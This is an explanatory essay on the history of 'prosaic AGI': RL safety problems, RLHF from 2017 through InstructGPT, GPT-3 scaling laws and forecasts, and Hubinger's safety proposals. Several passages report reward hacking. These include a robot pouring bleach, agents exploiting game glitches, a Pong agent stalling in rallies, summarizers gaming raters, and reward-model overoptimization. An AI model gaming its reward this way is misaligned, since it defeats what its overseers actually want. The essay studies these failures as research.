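- Safe exploration: the robot tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: the robot applies habits that it learned in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

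"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considered supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with the right answers attached, as well as RL. It expected similar issues in other kinds of system, and distributional shift can affect any of them. But the first trend it named as making the work more urgent was the growing promise of RL. Some of the problems made sense only for RL, and others became harder there. The paper also cited the increasing autonomy of AI systems. It said that systems that only output a recommendation to a person had "relatively limited potential to cause harm", unlike machines that control industrial processes. In 2016 a program that only produced text would have seemed one of the less worrying kinds.

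Reward hacking shows why agents seemed the natural case to study. A designer might notice that an office gets cleaner as a cleaning robot uses more bleach, and so reward the robot for using bleach. The robot can then earn a high reward by pouring bleach down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and a system that searches hard for reward is especially prone to it. Amodei and colleagues noted that RL agents were already exploiting glitches to win video games.

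They also outlined a remedy in their discussion of oversight. If careful human evaluations are too expensive to collect for every attempt, a program can collect a few, train a model to predict them, and use the predictions as the reward for the remaining attempts. They suggested Atari games as a test and warned that an agent might learn to exploit errors in the learned reward function.

### LeCun's cake

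Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook in 2016, thought the field gave the wrong weight to different kinds of learning. In talks that year, including a keynote at the NIPS machine learning conference the week OpenAI launched Universe, he compared intelligence to a cake. Most of the cake was unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from raw data without labels or rewards, for instance by predicting a hidden part of the data from the rest. Supervised learning was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry.

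LeCun argued that only prediction could provide enough information to set the many parameters of a large network. A reward is one number that arrives occasionally, so it gives the learner a few bits for some of its attempts. A label gives between 10 and 10,000 bits per example. Predicting the next frames of a video gives millions, because the system can get each pixel right or wrong.

AlphaGo Zero is a useful test of LeCun's argument about the shortage of reward. The result of a Go game is at most one bit, so the results of its 4.9 million training games held at most about 600 kilobytes of information, roughly as much as the text of a novel. Yet after training on those games, it won every game of its match against the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. This was possible because, as in AlphaZero, a search before each move (here 1,600 simulated continuations) gave the network a detailed target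 for every position. Such a search requires a perfect simulator, which can be built from the rules of Go but is not available for an office or a hospital. LeCun's argument is therefore stronger outside games, and it applied to Universe, where the agent had no simulator to search with and reward was scarce.

LeCun was mainly thinking of machines that learn how the physical world works by watching it, so his cake was not a forecast of large language models. He said that researchers knew how to make the icing and the cherry but not yet the cake. He therefore believed AGI still needed at least one major idea, contrary to the assumption behind prosaic AGI. Still, his proportions described the language models of 2022 rather well.

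### Learning a reward from human comparisons

In June 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind implemented the idea of a learned reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). They wanted to train agents on tasks that people can recognise when done well but can neither demonstrate nor define with a formula. For example, a person can easily tell whether a simulated one-legged robot has done a good backflip, but it is much harder to write a formula that scores backflips from the angles of the robot's joints.

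Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent acts, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward predicted by a second network, the reward model. In the second, a program selects pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and a person says which clip is better or that they are equally good. In the third, the reward model trains on these answers, and its new predictions become the agent's reward.

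To learn from a comparison, the reward model needs a rule that connects rewards with choices. Let R(A) be the sum of the rewards that it predicts over clip A. Christiano and colleagues assume that a person prefers A to B with probability

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

The Elo ratings of chess players work in a similar way, since the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. If the person prefers A, the loss for that comparison is

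−log P(A over B)

and if the person calls it a tie, the loss is the average of −log P(A over B) and −log P(B over A). For example, if R(A) = 2 and R(B) = 1, the model gives A a probability of 0.73. Its loss is 0.31 if the person does choose A and 1.31 if the person chooses B, in which case training moves the two sums closer together or reverses their order. This is the same cross-entropy loss that trains a network to predict the next move or the next word, applied to a person's choice. In practice the researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that a few careless answers would not distort the model.

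"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the true scores from the agent. For the robots, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match RL with the true score. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents learned a good deal on most of them but never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the true score with the same RL algorithm. An untrained agent almost never overtakes another car by chance, but people gave credit for getting closer to one.

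Teaching the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. For an Atari game, the labour cost about $36 at the American minimum wage and the computing about $25, so further savings in human time would not have made training much cheaper.

In one experiment, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start and did not update the reward model afterwards. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of what people wanted, and the agent maximised that part. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people had to keep giving feedback during training, because the agent kept reaching situations that the earlier comparisons did not cover.

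### The same method applied to text

The two formulas also apply to text, because R can be the score that a reward model gives to a paragraph. In September 2019 Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, published *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They replaced the game-playing agent with a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. A person read four continuations of the same text and picked the best one, and a reward model learned to predict the choice. The researchers used PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, to train the language model to write continuations that the reward model scored highly.

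Text made one addition necessary. A reward model learns from samples that the language model wrote early on, and its scores for very different text may mean little. An RL algorithm searching for high scores could end up with strings of words that nobody would want to read. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If x is the prompt and y the response, the model trains on

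r(x, y) − β · log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π the probability that the model in training gives to the response, and ρ the probability that the original model gave to it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has raised the probability of a response from 0.001 to 0.02, the ratio is 20 and its logarithm is about 3, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.3.

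With this penalty, one can work out what training is aiming for. The best possible model gives each response a probability proportional to

ρ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

In other words, it reweights the original model's probabilities by reward. In the earlier example, 20 doctors out of 100 recognised a rare disease, so a model that imitates them gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.2. If the correct answer earns 1 more point of reward than the common mistake, the ideal probability of the correct diagnosis rises to about 0.40 with β = 1, about 0.65 with β = 0.5, and more than 0.999 with β = 0.1. So RL can take a model well beyond most of the people it imitated, provided that the reward is right. But if the original model gave the correct diagnosis a probability of zero, no reward can raise it. In practice an answer with a tiny probability has much the same problem, because the model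 never produces it and so never receives the reward.

AlphaGo Zero had no such penalty. It started from random weights, and its designers wanted training to move it as far from them as possible. A language model trained with the penalty keeps most of what it learned in pretraining, including grammar and facts about the world, and RL changes which of its possible responses it tends to give.

The 2019 results were mixed. For continuing a story in a cheerful tone, 5,000 comparisons were enough, and people preferred the result to the original model's text 86% of the time. For summaries, the researchers used 60,000 comparisons and got a model that mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The raters liked these summaries, perhaps because looking for copied sentences is an easy way to check accuracy. As in the bleach example, training rewarded a proxy for the goal, in this case whatever the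 raters tended to approve.

A programming error in the same project was a clearer warning. It reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model learned to produce the text the raters liked least, still in fluent English. Because the raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low marks, the model was writing little else by the time the researchers woke up and stopped the run.

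A year later Stiennon, Long Ouyang and colleagues returned to summaries in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*. They gathered more than 60,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and worked much more closely with the raters to make sure they agreed on what made a summary good. People chose the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model over the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only imitated the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. RL on human judgements had produced better summaries than the posters wrote, which imitation had not, as Christiano's argument about judging and producing would suggest.

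The researchers also weakened the penalty step by step to see what it prevented. The summaries improved at first, but beyond a certain point people liked them less and less while the reward model's scores kept rising, until higher scores went with worse summaries. The Pong agent that played endless rallies had failed for the same reason.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI turned this research into a product in early 2022, which Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues described in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. They started with GPT-3, a language model with up to 175 billion parameters that continued text well but often did not do what users asked. Given a request to explain the moon landing to a child, it might produce a list of similar requests, since a document that begins with one such request could plausibly continue with more.

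The training had three stages. First, about 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these responses on some 13,000 prompts. Second, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of another 33,000 prompts. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and used them to train a 6-billion-parameter reward model with the loss from 2017. Third, they used PPO to train the language model against the reward model on 31,000 further prompts, with the penalty for drift. They mixed in some ordinary text prediction at this stage to stop the model from getting worse at other language tasks.

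In 85% of comparisons between models with 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred the responses of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the largest GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. But all these figures measure what a small group of people liked, not how the model would behave when the stakes were high.

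By then Christiano had left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center. Filan, introducing him on a podcast, said he had eventually run OpenAI's language model alignment team. His work, like the method, had moved from agents in simulated worlds to text. He also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, which used, nearly unchanged, his formula for comparing clips of a simulated robot.

InstructGPT is still formally an RL agent. Its situation is the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or piece of a word, from a list of about 50,000), and it is trained to maximise a reward. But its environment is very simple. The model receives a prompt, writes a response and gets one score from the reward model, and then the episode ends. Its response doesn't change a world in which it must then act, whereas OpenAI Five's 20,000 decisions in each game affected the situations it faced later. Of the problems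 that Amodei and colleagues had posed for the cleaning robot, safe exploration hardly arises here, because the worst a model can do in training is write a bad paragraph. Reward hacking and scalable oversight matter as much as before, because the reward is now a network's estimate of human judgement.

The share of training compute spent on RL had changed even more than the environment. Berner and colleagues reported that OpenAI Five used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, all of it for RL. A petaflop/s-day is a day's work by a machine that does a million billion operations a second. For the largest InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported 3,640 petaflop/s-days for pretraining and 60 for the RL stage, so RL used less than 2% of the total, which fits LeCun's comparison of RL to the cherry on a cake.

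OpenAI's researchers described the RL stage of InstructGPT as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out, and they thought RL could teach the model relatively little that was new. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, had learned all of its ability through RL. Someone who pictured prosaic AGI in 2022 as a larger InstructGPT therefore gave RL a much smaller role than Christiano had given it in 2016, even though InstructGPT's RL algorithm came from the game-playing agents he had written about.

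## GPT-3 and the use of the term in 2020 and 2021

GPT-3 changed many people's expectations before OpenAI turned it into InstructGPT. When OpenAI published it at the end of May 2020, it had been trained only to predict text, but it could attempt many other tasks once a user described them or gave a few examples. In 2016 OpenAI had hoped to get this kind of flexibility from an agent trained on Universe, but GPT-3 learned it from text alone.

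### A text predictor that learned tasks from its prompt

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its parameters for every prediction. It had nearly the same design as GPT-2 from the year before; both are transformers, a kind of network built around attention.

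Most of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers removed duplicates and kept the pages that most resembled good writing, which cut the Common Crawl text from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. They added other web pages, two collections of books and the English Wikipedia, and sampled more often from the sources they considered better. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. Its training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but included less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

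Until then, researchers had usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples of that task. Brown and colleagues instead put the task in the prompt. For example, a prompt might list several English words, each followed by its French translation, and end with an English word on its own. GPT-3 continues the text, and the most probable continuation is the missing translation. This is called in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the next user has to supply the examples again.

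Ordinary text gives a network some practice at this. A document often repeats a small task, as a glossary or a page of sums does. A network predicts the later repetitions better if it can work out the pattern from the earlier ones.

The researchers tested GPT-3 with an instruction alone, with one example, and with as many examples as fitted into its window of 2,048 tokens, usually between 10 and 100. Some of the results, in per cent, were as follows:

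| Test | Best earlier system | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, one example | GPT-3, many examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.0 | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 68.0 | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| StoryCloze (ending of a story) | 91.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 87.7 |
| HellaSwag (next event in a scene) | 85.6 | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 45.5 | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
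| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 44.5 | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |

GPT-3 set records on two of these tests and fell short on the other four, where most of its competitors had trained on the task. The benefit it got from examples was more surprising than the scores. In LAMBADA, the answer is always the single word that ends the passage, but nothing in the passage indicates this, so a text predictor gives some probability to longer continuations. A few solved examples make the format clear. They raised GPT-3's accuracy by 10 points but lowered that of the smallest model, which had 125 million parameters, by almost 20. Across 42 tests, performance improved faster with model size when models were given many examples than when they were given none, which suggests that larger models were better at picking up a task.

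Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or only recognises one from its training. The difference matters for AGI because a general intelligence has to deal with situations that nobody has written about. GPT-3 did fairly well on some tasks chosen because the training text was unlikely to contain them, such as using an invented word in a sentence after being given its definition. But it did poorly on some tests of judging whether one statement follows from another. A programming error had also left some test material in the training data, although the researchers found that this had little effect on most results.

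### A law for the loss

GPT-3 was also a test of a forecast. Four months earlier, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), another OpenAI paper, had reported that the loss of a transformer falls smoothly as the network grows. If it has all the text it can use, the loss per token is

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only translate tokens into numbers, and N_c is about 8.8 × 10^13.

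This formula gives a loss of about 2.30 for GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and 1.60 for GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The loss for one prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, so these averages correspond to typical probabilities of 0.10 and 0.20. A network more than a hundred times as large is therefore about twice as good at guessing the next token. Doubling the number of parameters reduces the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

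A similar law relates the loss to the compute used in training. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 and its smaller versions followed this trend over a further hundredfold increase in compute, with only small deviations. The law made larger models a fairly safe investment for anyone who wanted a lower loss. But it didn't predict what a model could do at a given loss, such as whether it could learn in context.

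The formula also can't hold at every scale, because it implies that the loss falls towards zero as the network grows, and nobody could predict every word that people write. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore adds a constant for the loss that scaling can't remove. It treats such laws as descriptions of a limited range, since the slope can change outside that range.

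The most important revision, in 2022, concerned how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. The 2020 analysis had favoured very large networks trained on relatively little text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports experiments with more than 400 models and concludes that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 was trained on 1.7.

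The compute for a training run is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. By the revised rule, OpenAI would have used GPT-3's training compute better on a network of about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. The researchers tested the rule with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed both GPT-3 and Gopher, which had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla and used the same training compute. Other groups have since confirmed that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), though the best ratio seems to depend on the quality of the text.

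### What readers concluded

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, drew the most sweeping conclusions from GPT-3. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 and later expanded, Gwern distinguishes two claims that resemble the broad and narrow theses.

The first is the strong scaling hypothesis, that once researchers have an architecture that works at any size, they can train ever larger networks on varied enough data and tasks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well. The hypothesis isn't specific to text, and some of Gwern's evidence came from reinforcement learning (RL). This included OpenAI Five and experiments in which agents trained on hundreds of game levels learned only those levels, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with new ones. Gwern contrasted this with a weaker hypothesis attributed to DeepMind, that AGI needs a lot of compute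 but also several algorithms that somebody still has to invent. An AGI that depended on such new algorithms might not be prosaic.

Gwern's "pretraining thesis" is that a model would have to understand the world to predict text as well as a person can. Early in training, a network reduces its loss by learning which letters are common, then how to spell, then which words go together. Once it has learned these regularities, the remaining ones are harder to learn. Gwern's example is a sentence about a woman named Janelle who eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that can't connect names with pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss. Spread over the 73 characters of the sentence, that is only 0.014 bits per character, yet any human reader would notice the mistake.

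Gwern estimated that language models performed at between 1 and 2 bits per character and people at about 0.7. On this view, closing the remaining gap would take much of what we call reasoning, such as remembering that someone in a story died ten sentences ago. A model that closed the gap could replace people in any job that consists of writing text.

This argument is about what a very low loss would mean, not whether training can reach it. Gwern admitted that the argument had long felt like a magic trick. Perhaps training would need more text than exists, or the networks would keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. Gwern concluded from GPT-3 that the approach apparently worked.

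One of the essay's calculations overstates the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Gwern estimated that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73. But the GPT-2 figure is in bits, while the GPT-3 figure comes from a formula that uses natural logarithms. In the same units, GPT-2's loss was 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced it by about a quarter. Gwern also calculated that another thousandfold increase in compute would reduce the loss to 1.24, a further 28%. In percentage terms, that is slightly larger than the corrected reduction from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so the correction if anything helps the case for scaling.

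Even so, Gwern did not think text prediction was enough. On whether GPT was part of AGI, he wrote in the essay, "Not the whole picture, but a big part", and used LeCun's cake analogy to say that the cake layers were finally rising. He imagined a future network a hundred times larger, trained on video, images and robot data as well as text. It would be the backbone of an RL agent that learns and plans across thousands of tasks, like MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. This view matches the broad thesis, with language models in an important supporting role.

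Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, came closer to the narrow thesis in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a LessWrong post from July 2020. Jones used "overhang" to mean a situation in which people have been able to build transformative AI for some time without realising it. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million in computing and $10 million in labour, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent about $100 billion a year on research and capital investment. Jones thought a billion-dollar project to scale GPT-3 up a hundredfold was entirely plausible, and that GPT-3 would set off such projects within months. He also found it plausible that a successor a thousand times larger than GPT-3 would be obviously superior to humans in a wide range of economic activities.

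Jones's description of that successor mentions no rewards, robots or new algorithms. He did not claim it would be an AGI, though, and he acknowledged that performance might stop improving first, leaving people with a very good search engine.

He was responding to *Developmental Stages of GPTs*, a post from the same month by a forum user called orthonormal. The post also considered how far the GPT line might go, so it discussed the narrow thesis seriously without necessarily asserting it.

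Leo Gao's *Building AGI Using Language Models*, a blog post from August 2020, falls between the two theses. Gao did not consider GPT-3 an AGI, since it had no lasting memory and pursued no goals. But Gao argued that text contains information about nearly everything, so a good enough language model could serve as a model of the world inside a larger system that has goals and can plan. This counts as the narrow thesis if a short program could supply the other parts, since almost all of the system's capability would then come from text prediction, but not if those parts had to learn by trial and error.

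Alex Irpan, who worked on machine learning for robots, published a forecast with dates the same month, in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020). He defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds humans at 95% or more of economically valuable work. His estimates changed as follows:

| Chance of AGI | Forecast in 2015 | Forecast in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | by 2045 | by 2035 |
| 50% | by 2050 | by 2045 |
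| 90% | by 2070 | by 2070 |

Irpan said that he chose the particular years by gut feeling and that his reasons for changing them, of which GPT-3 was only one, mattered more. He had changed his estimates before people began to experiment with GPT-3, and wrote that it alone was no reason to change them radically. He also thought he had underestimated how much research tools improve. In 2015 he had guessed that half of the progress towards AGI would come from compute and half from better algorithms. By 2020 his guess was 65% from compute and 35% from algorithms.

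Irpan's argument about labels helps explain why attention moved from RL to text. He had expected progress to slow because larger networks would need more labelled data. It is much harder for a company to hire people to label ten times as many examples than to define a network ten times as large. He noted that RL has a similar difficulty, since people have to specify and check the reward. Text needs no labels, so OpenAI could make GPT-3 larger without a matching increase in human work.

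Irpan's scenario for how AGI might arrive soon began with models at least as large as GPT-3 making programmers more productive. The profits would pay for more hardware, and the next models would learn from images, video and sound together with text. He thought this unlikely because too many things had to go right. The scenario supports the broad thesis more than the narrow one, because text is only the first of several kinds of data. However, he remarked that a system arguably needs only text to pretend to be human.

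### Doubts about GPT-3, and the replies

People were often disappointed by GPT-3 at first. The blogger nostalgebraist titled a post about it "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper", and Gwern recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 follow-up, that this had been the general view. Critics objected that the model was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 but had improved only moderately on the standard tests. The table of results above partly supports them. On Natural Questions, a network with about a sixteenth of GPT-3's parameters, fine-tuned for such questions, got 36.6% right, while GPT-3 got 29.9%.

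One reply, in the forum exchange *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, was that GPT-3 mattered because the trend had continued when most critics of simple scaling expected it to stop. Both sides could be right, because they were judging GPT-3 for different purposes. Someone who wanted to answer questions in 2020 had good reason to prefer the smaller, fine-tuned system. For forecasting, it mattered more that GPT-3 had improved at nearly everything without a change of method.

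Nostalgebraist also argued that the trend was about to end. The 2020 paper had noted that its laws would eventually contradict each other. If developers followed its advice and spent most of their extra compute on larger networks, the law for compute would predict a lower loss than the law for data allowed. The paper put the crossing at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters. GPT-3 had already used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, more than a third of that compute. A reader raised this in response to Jones's post, *Are we in an AI overhang?*, adding that a far larger GPT was still possible but would be limited by data instead of compute.

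Jones had listed the same problem among his possible constraints. The researchers had tested the laws on short passages of 1,024 tokens, and he suggested that the result might depend on that length. Another commenter replied that GPT-3's architecture was far from the best available. The commenter cited an informal test in which XLNet, a year-old model with 0.4 billion parameters, learned from examples about as well as a 5-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Irpan took the contradiction as a sign that models would improve at a different rate, not that they would stop improving.

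The reader who pointed to data was largely right. Chinchilla showed that the 2020 recipe trained networks on too little text, and that correcting this improved them considerably with the same amount of compute. Nostalgebraist was right that the published laws would soon break down, but the cause turned out to be a fault in the recipe. Developers later trained models with far more than 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, and the models kept improving.

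Jones's forecast did badly. Nine months later a reader pointed out that nobody had announced a project with anything like 100 times GPT-3's compute, although Google had built a model with many more parameters. Jones agreed, called his post "pretty 'shrill'", and said he was not unhappy to have been wrong. He had assumed his reaction to GPT-3 was typical, but he knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it. He had been wrong about how quickly companies would spend the money, which is a separate matter from what a larger model could do.

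Irpan's main doubt was whether GPT-3's success would extend beyond language. By 2015, learning without labels had produced useful representations of words but nothing comparable for images. Perhaps language is unusually well suited to this kind of training because sentences are made of parts that recombine. In that case, GPT-3 would be a poor guide to how a network might learn from video or a robot's sensors.

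He also wrote that GPT-3 had no notion of intent or agency, and that changing its training to add them would probably be much harder than it sounds. Gwern disagreed in a later appendix to the essay, arguing that writers and their characters usually pursue goals, so a network that predicts their text well has to model how someone plans and acts. Given the right prompt, it can then imitate such a person. Gwern pointed to SayCan, a system in which a language model broke down a spoken request for a can of Coke into steps that a robot carried out.

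SayCan shows that a text predictor can choose sensible actions, which weakens the contrast between a language model and an agent. But the model learned from human writing which actions are sensible. Christiano expected RL because he thought imitation might not go far beyond human level, and Gwern's argument about agency doesn't address that possibility.

### How writers used the word "prosaic"

People could make these arguments about scaling without the word "prosaic". Irpan did not use it when he wrote that AGI could come soon only by "not needing many more new ideas", which is very close to Christiano's definition. The word appeared mainly in discussions of what GPT-3 meant for alignment research.

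Jones used the word "prosaic" in July 2020, in the discussion under his own post. He wrote that a lot of AI safety work looked as though it would help make safe a hypothetical kind of AI, one that improves itself and grows without warning out of an innocuous program, rather than "the prosaic ones we're actually building". He thought it was fairly lucky that the alarm had come from a language model.

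Jones's usage differs from Christiano's in two ways. Christiano had applied the word to an AGI that people might build one day, while Jones applied it to AI systems that already existed. Jones also had GPT-3 in mind, since it was the subject of his post. However, his phrase covers any system then under construction, and people in the same discussion later talked about the networks in Tesla's cars. His comment is therefore early evidence that the word was being applied to current systems, and somewhat weaker evidence that it was being applied to language models in particular.

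The replies kept to the older meaning. One commenter listed reasons why a researcher might still work on "non-prosaic" safety. The researcher might disagree about how likely prosaic AGI was, think it so hopeless to align that they planned for a world in which AGI came late, or see no clear way to contribute. They might also be less productive after changing fields, perhaps working at 0.6 of their usual rate for a long time. If each kind of work is useful only when AGI turns out to be of that kind, and p is the probability that AGI will be prosaic, then changing fields is worthwhile only if 0.6p > 1 − p, or p > 0.625. This is much higher than the 10% that Christiano had thought sufficient, mainly because he was considering the priorities of a whole field and gave extra weight to an early arrival. The list does not mention any architecture, so the commenter could have had any existing method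 in mind.

In another reply, a commenter imagined a small organisation in 2010 that tried to align scaled-up versions of that year's best AI designs. It would probably have had some early successes that led nowhere, because deep learning soon replaced those designs. Its results might have attracted talent and money that it could have moved to deep learning, or its choice of designs might have made it a laughing stock by 2015. The scenario is similar to Christiano's thought experiment about 1990, but less encouraging. It also shows that the commenter understood "prosaic" as relative to a date, since scaling up the best design of 2010 would have produced neither a language model like GPT-3 nor a deep RL agent.

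By 2021 people were using a different example. In one exchange from that year, participants discussed an imaginary GPT-17, named as a successor to GPT-3, that handled several kinds of data and had reinforcement learning added to it. This system does not fit the narrow thesis very well, because text prediction is only one of its ingredients and RL appears again, now as an addition to a language model, much as it did in InstructGPT the following year. One reply said that "prosaic" had never meant "dumb", which agrees with the 2016 essay, where the builders still had plenty of engineering to do. Someone evidently thought this correction was necessary, so some readers may have taken the word to mean only scaling.

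Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher, gave prosaic alignment its own section in an unfinished overview of the field, so by then it was evidently an established category of research. But a section heading is weak evidence of which systems readers had in mind.

The clearest example of the narrower use is a later forum comment that links prosaic AGI directly to scaled-up language models. It is only one comment, and the uses from 2020 and 2021 do not fully match it. Jones meant existing systems, his critics meant AGI from existing methods in general, and the imaginary GPT-17 combined a language model with RL.

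## Writers who kept other routes open after GPT-3

People writing about GPT-3 had language models in mind, so their texts may exaggerate how far the idea of prosaic AGI had narrowed. Texts on other subjects from the same years are better evidence. Between May 2020 and May 2022, several alignment researchers, forecasters and reinforcement learning (RL) specialists discussed how people might build a very capable AI, and they usually treated language models as one route among several.

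For comparison, the pre-GPT-3 forum post *Tabooing ‘Agent’ for Prosaic Alignment* describes prosaic AGI development as using a lot of "dumb" compute to get around a poor understanding of intelligence. Like Christiano's black box, this description fits a game-playing agent and a text predictor equally well.

### Hubinger's eleven proposals

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger, a research fellow at MIRI, compared only plans for systems built under "the current machine learning paradigm", which is close to Christiano's condition. The paper is dated 29 May 2020, within days of GPT-3's publication, and still uses GPT-2 as its example of a successful predictive model. It therefore records the routes an alignment researcher took seriously before GPT-3 could have influenced him much.

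Each plan combines a way of training a capable system with a way of checking it for dangerous behaviour, such as tools for looking inside the network. Sorted by their training alone, the plans are as follows:

| What the plan trains | Training signal | Proposals | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that acts in an environment | Reward from the environment or from a model of human judgement | RL with transparency tools; narrow reward modelling; recursive reward modelling | 3 |
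| A question-answering system | Imitation of a person who has the system's help | Imitative amplification, with two different kinds of check | 2 |
| A question-answering or debating system | Human approval, or winning a debate | Approval-based amplification; debate | 2 |
| A question-answering system tied to an RL task | Imitation, plus reward or the prediction of an RL agent | Amplification with an added RL objective; amplification alongside RL | 2 |
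| A predictive model for people to study | Prediction | Microscope AI | 1 |
| A solver of scientific and mathematical problems | Not specified | STEM AI | 1 |

Seven of the eleven plans use reinforcement learning somewhere, counting those that reward a model for gaining approval or winning a debate. Only microscope AI relies on prediction alone, and in that plan people study what the model has learned and make the decisions themselves. However, six of the plans produce a system that answers questions or argues in words, and a developer could have started any of those six from a language model.

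In imitative amplification, a version of Christiano's iterated amplification, the model learns only by imitation, which bears on his reason for expecting RL. For example, someone who is asked whether a bridge is safe could question the model separately about the steel, the wind and the foundations, then combine its answers. Once the model has learned to give the combined answer by itself, the person can use it to tackle something harder. Because the person has better help in each round, the model imitating them might end up well beyond any unaided human. Hubinger warned that this would fail if hard problems need flashes of insight that a large group of people consulting each other can't reproduce.

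Hubinger also thought that RL in a complicated environment could be much more expensive than language modelling, because the agent has to generate its own data and learns little from each attempt. This difference matters only if language modelling can also produce a powerful system. He thought that depended on whether developers must train agents explicitly, which he called "very much an open question". A model might instead pick up agency by imitating people. He expected imitation of human language to compete well at general decision-making but not at fine motor control.

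### A trillion times more compute

Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher studying AI forecasts for the Center on Long-Term Risk, approached the matter from the opposite direction. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, imagined that in 2016 a fairy made all computers a trillion (10^12) times faster, and asked what people could have built by the end of 2020 with the ideas of the time. A project with GPT-3's budget of about 10^23 operations would have had 10^35. He sketched five systems:

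- OmegaStar is a version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, enlarged ten million times to about the size of a human brain. It learns some 30,000 video games. With the remaining compute it also learns to predict text, images and video, and chats with billions of people.
- Amp(GPT-7) begins with a transformer that has 10^17 parameters, nearly 600,000 times as many as GPT-3, trained on the world's text, audio and video. Many calls to this model then work together like a bureaucracy, in which some divide up a task, some do the parts and some combine the results. Developers run 50,000 such bureaucracies, copy the best with variations, and repeat this for 50,000 generations.
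- Crystal Nights simulates evolution on a virtual planet. By one estimate this would take 10^41 operations, a million times the budget, so Kokotajlo suggests shortcuts such as starting with large-brained animals and giving them food for solving puzzles.
- Skunkworks spends a million times more compute on engineering simulations to make them more detailed, and tries 1,000 variations of each design over 1,000 generations.
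- Neuromorph copies the rough layout of a scanned human brain, fills in the missing details at random and simulates a year of its life. One run costs about 10^25 operations, so there is enough compute for ten billion runs in search of a version that works.

Only Amp(GPT-7) is built around a language model, and even there trial and error selects the final system. Predicting text is one of thousands of tasks for OmegaStar. Crystal Nights turns Christiano's argument from evolution into an engineering project. Together the five cover more than the broad thesis does, because simulating evolution or a brain is not deep learning in the usual sense.

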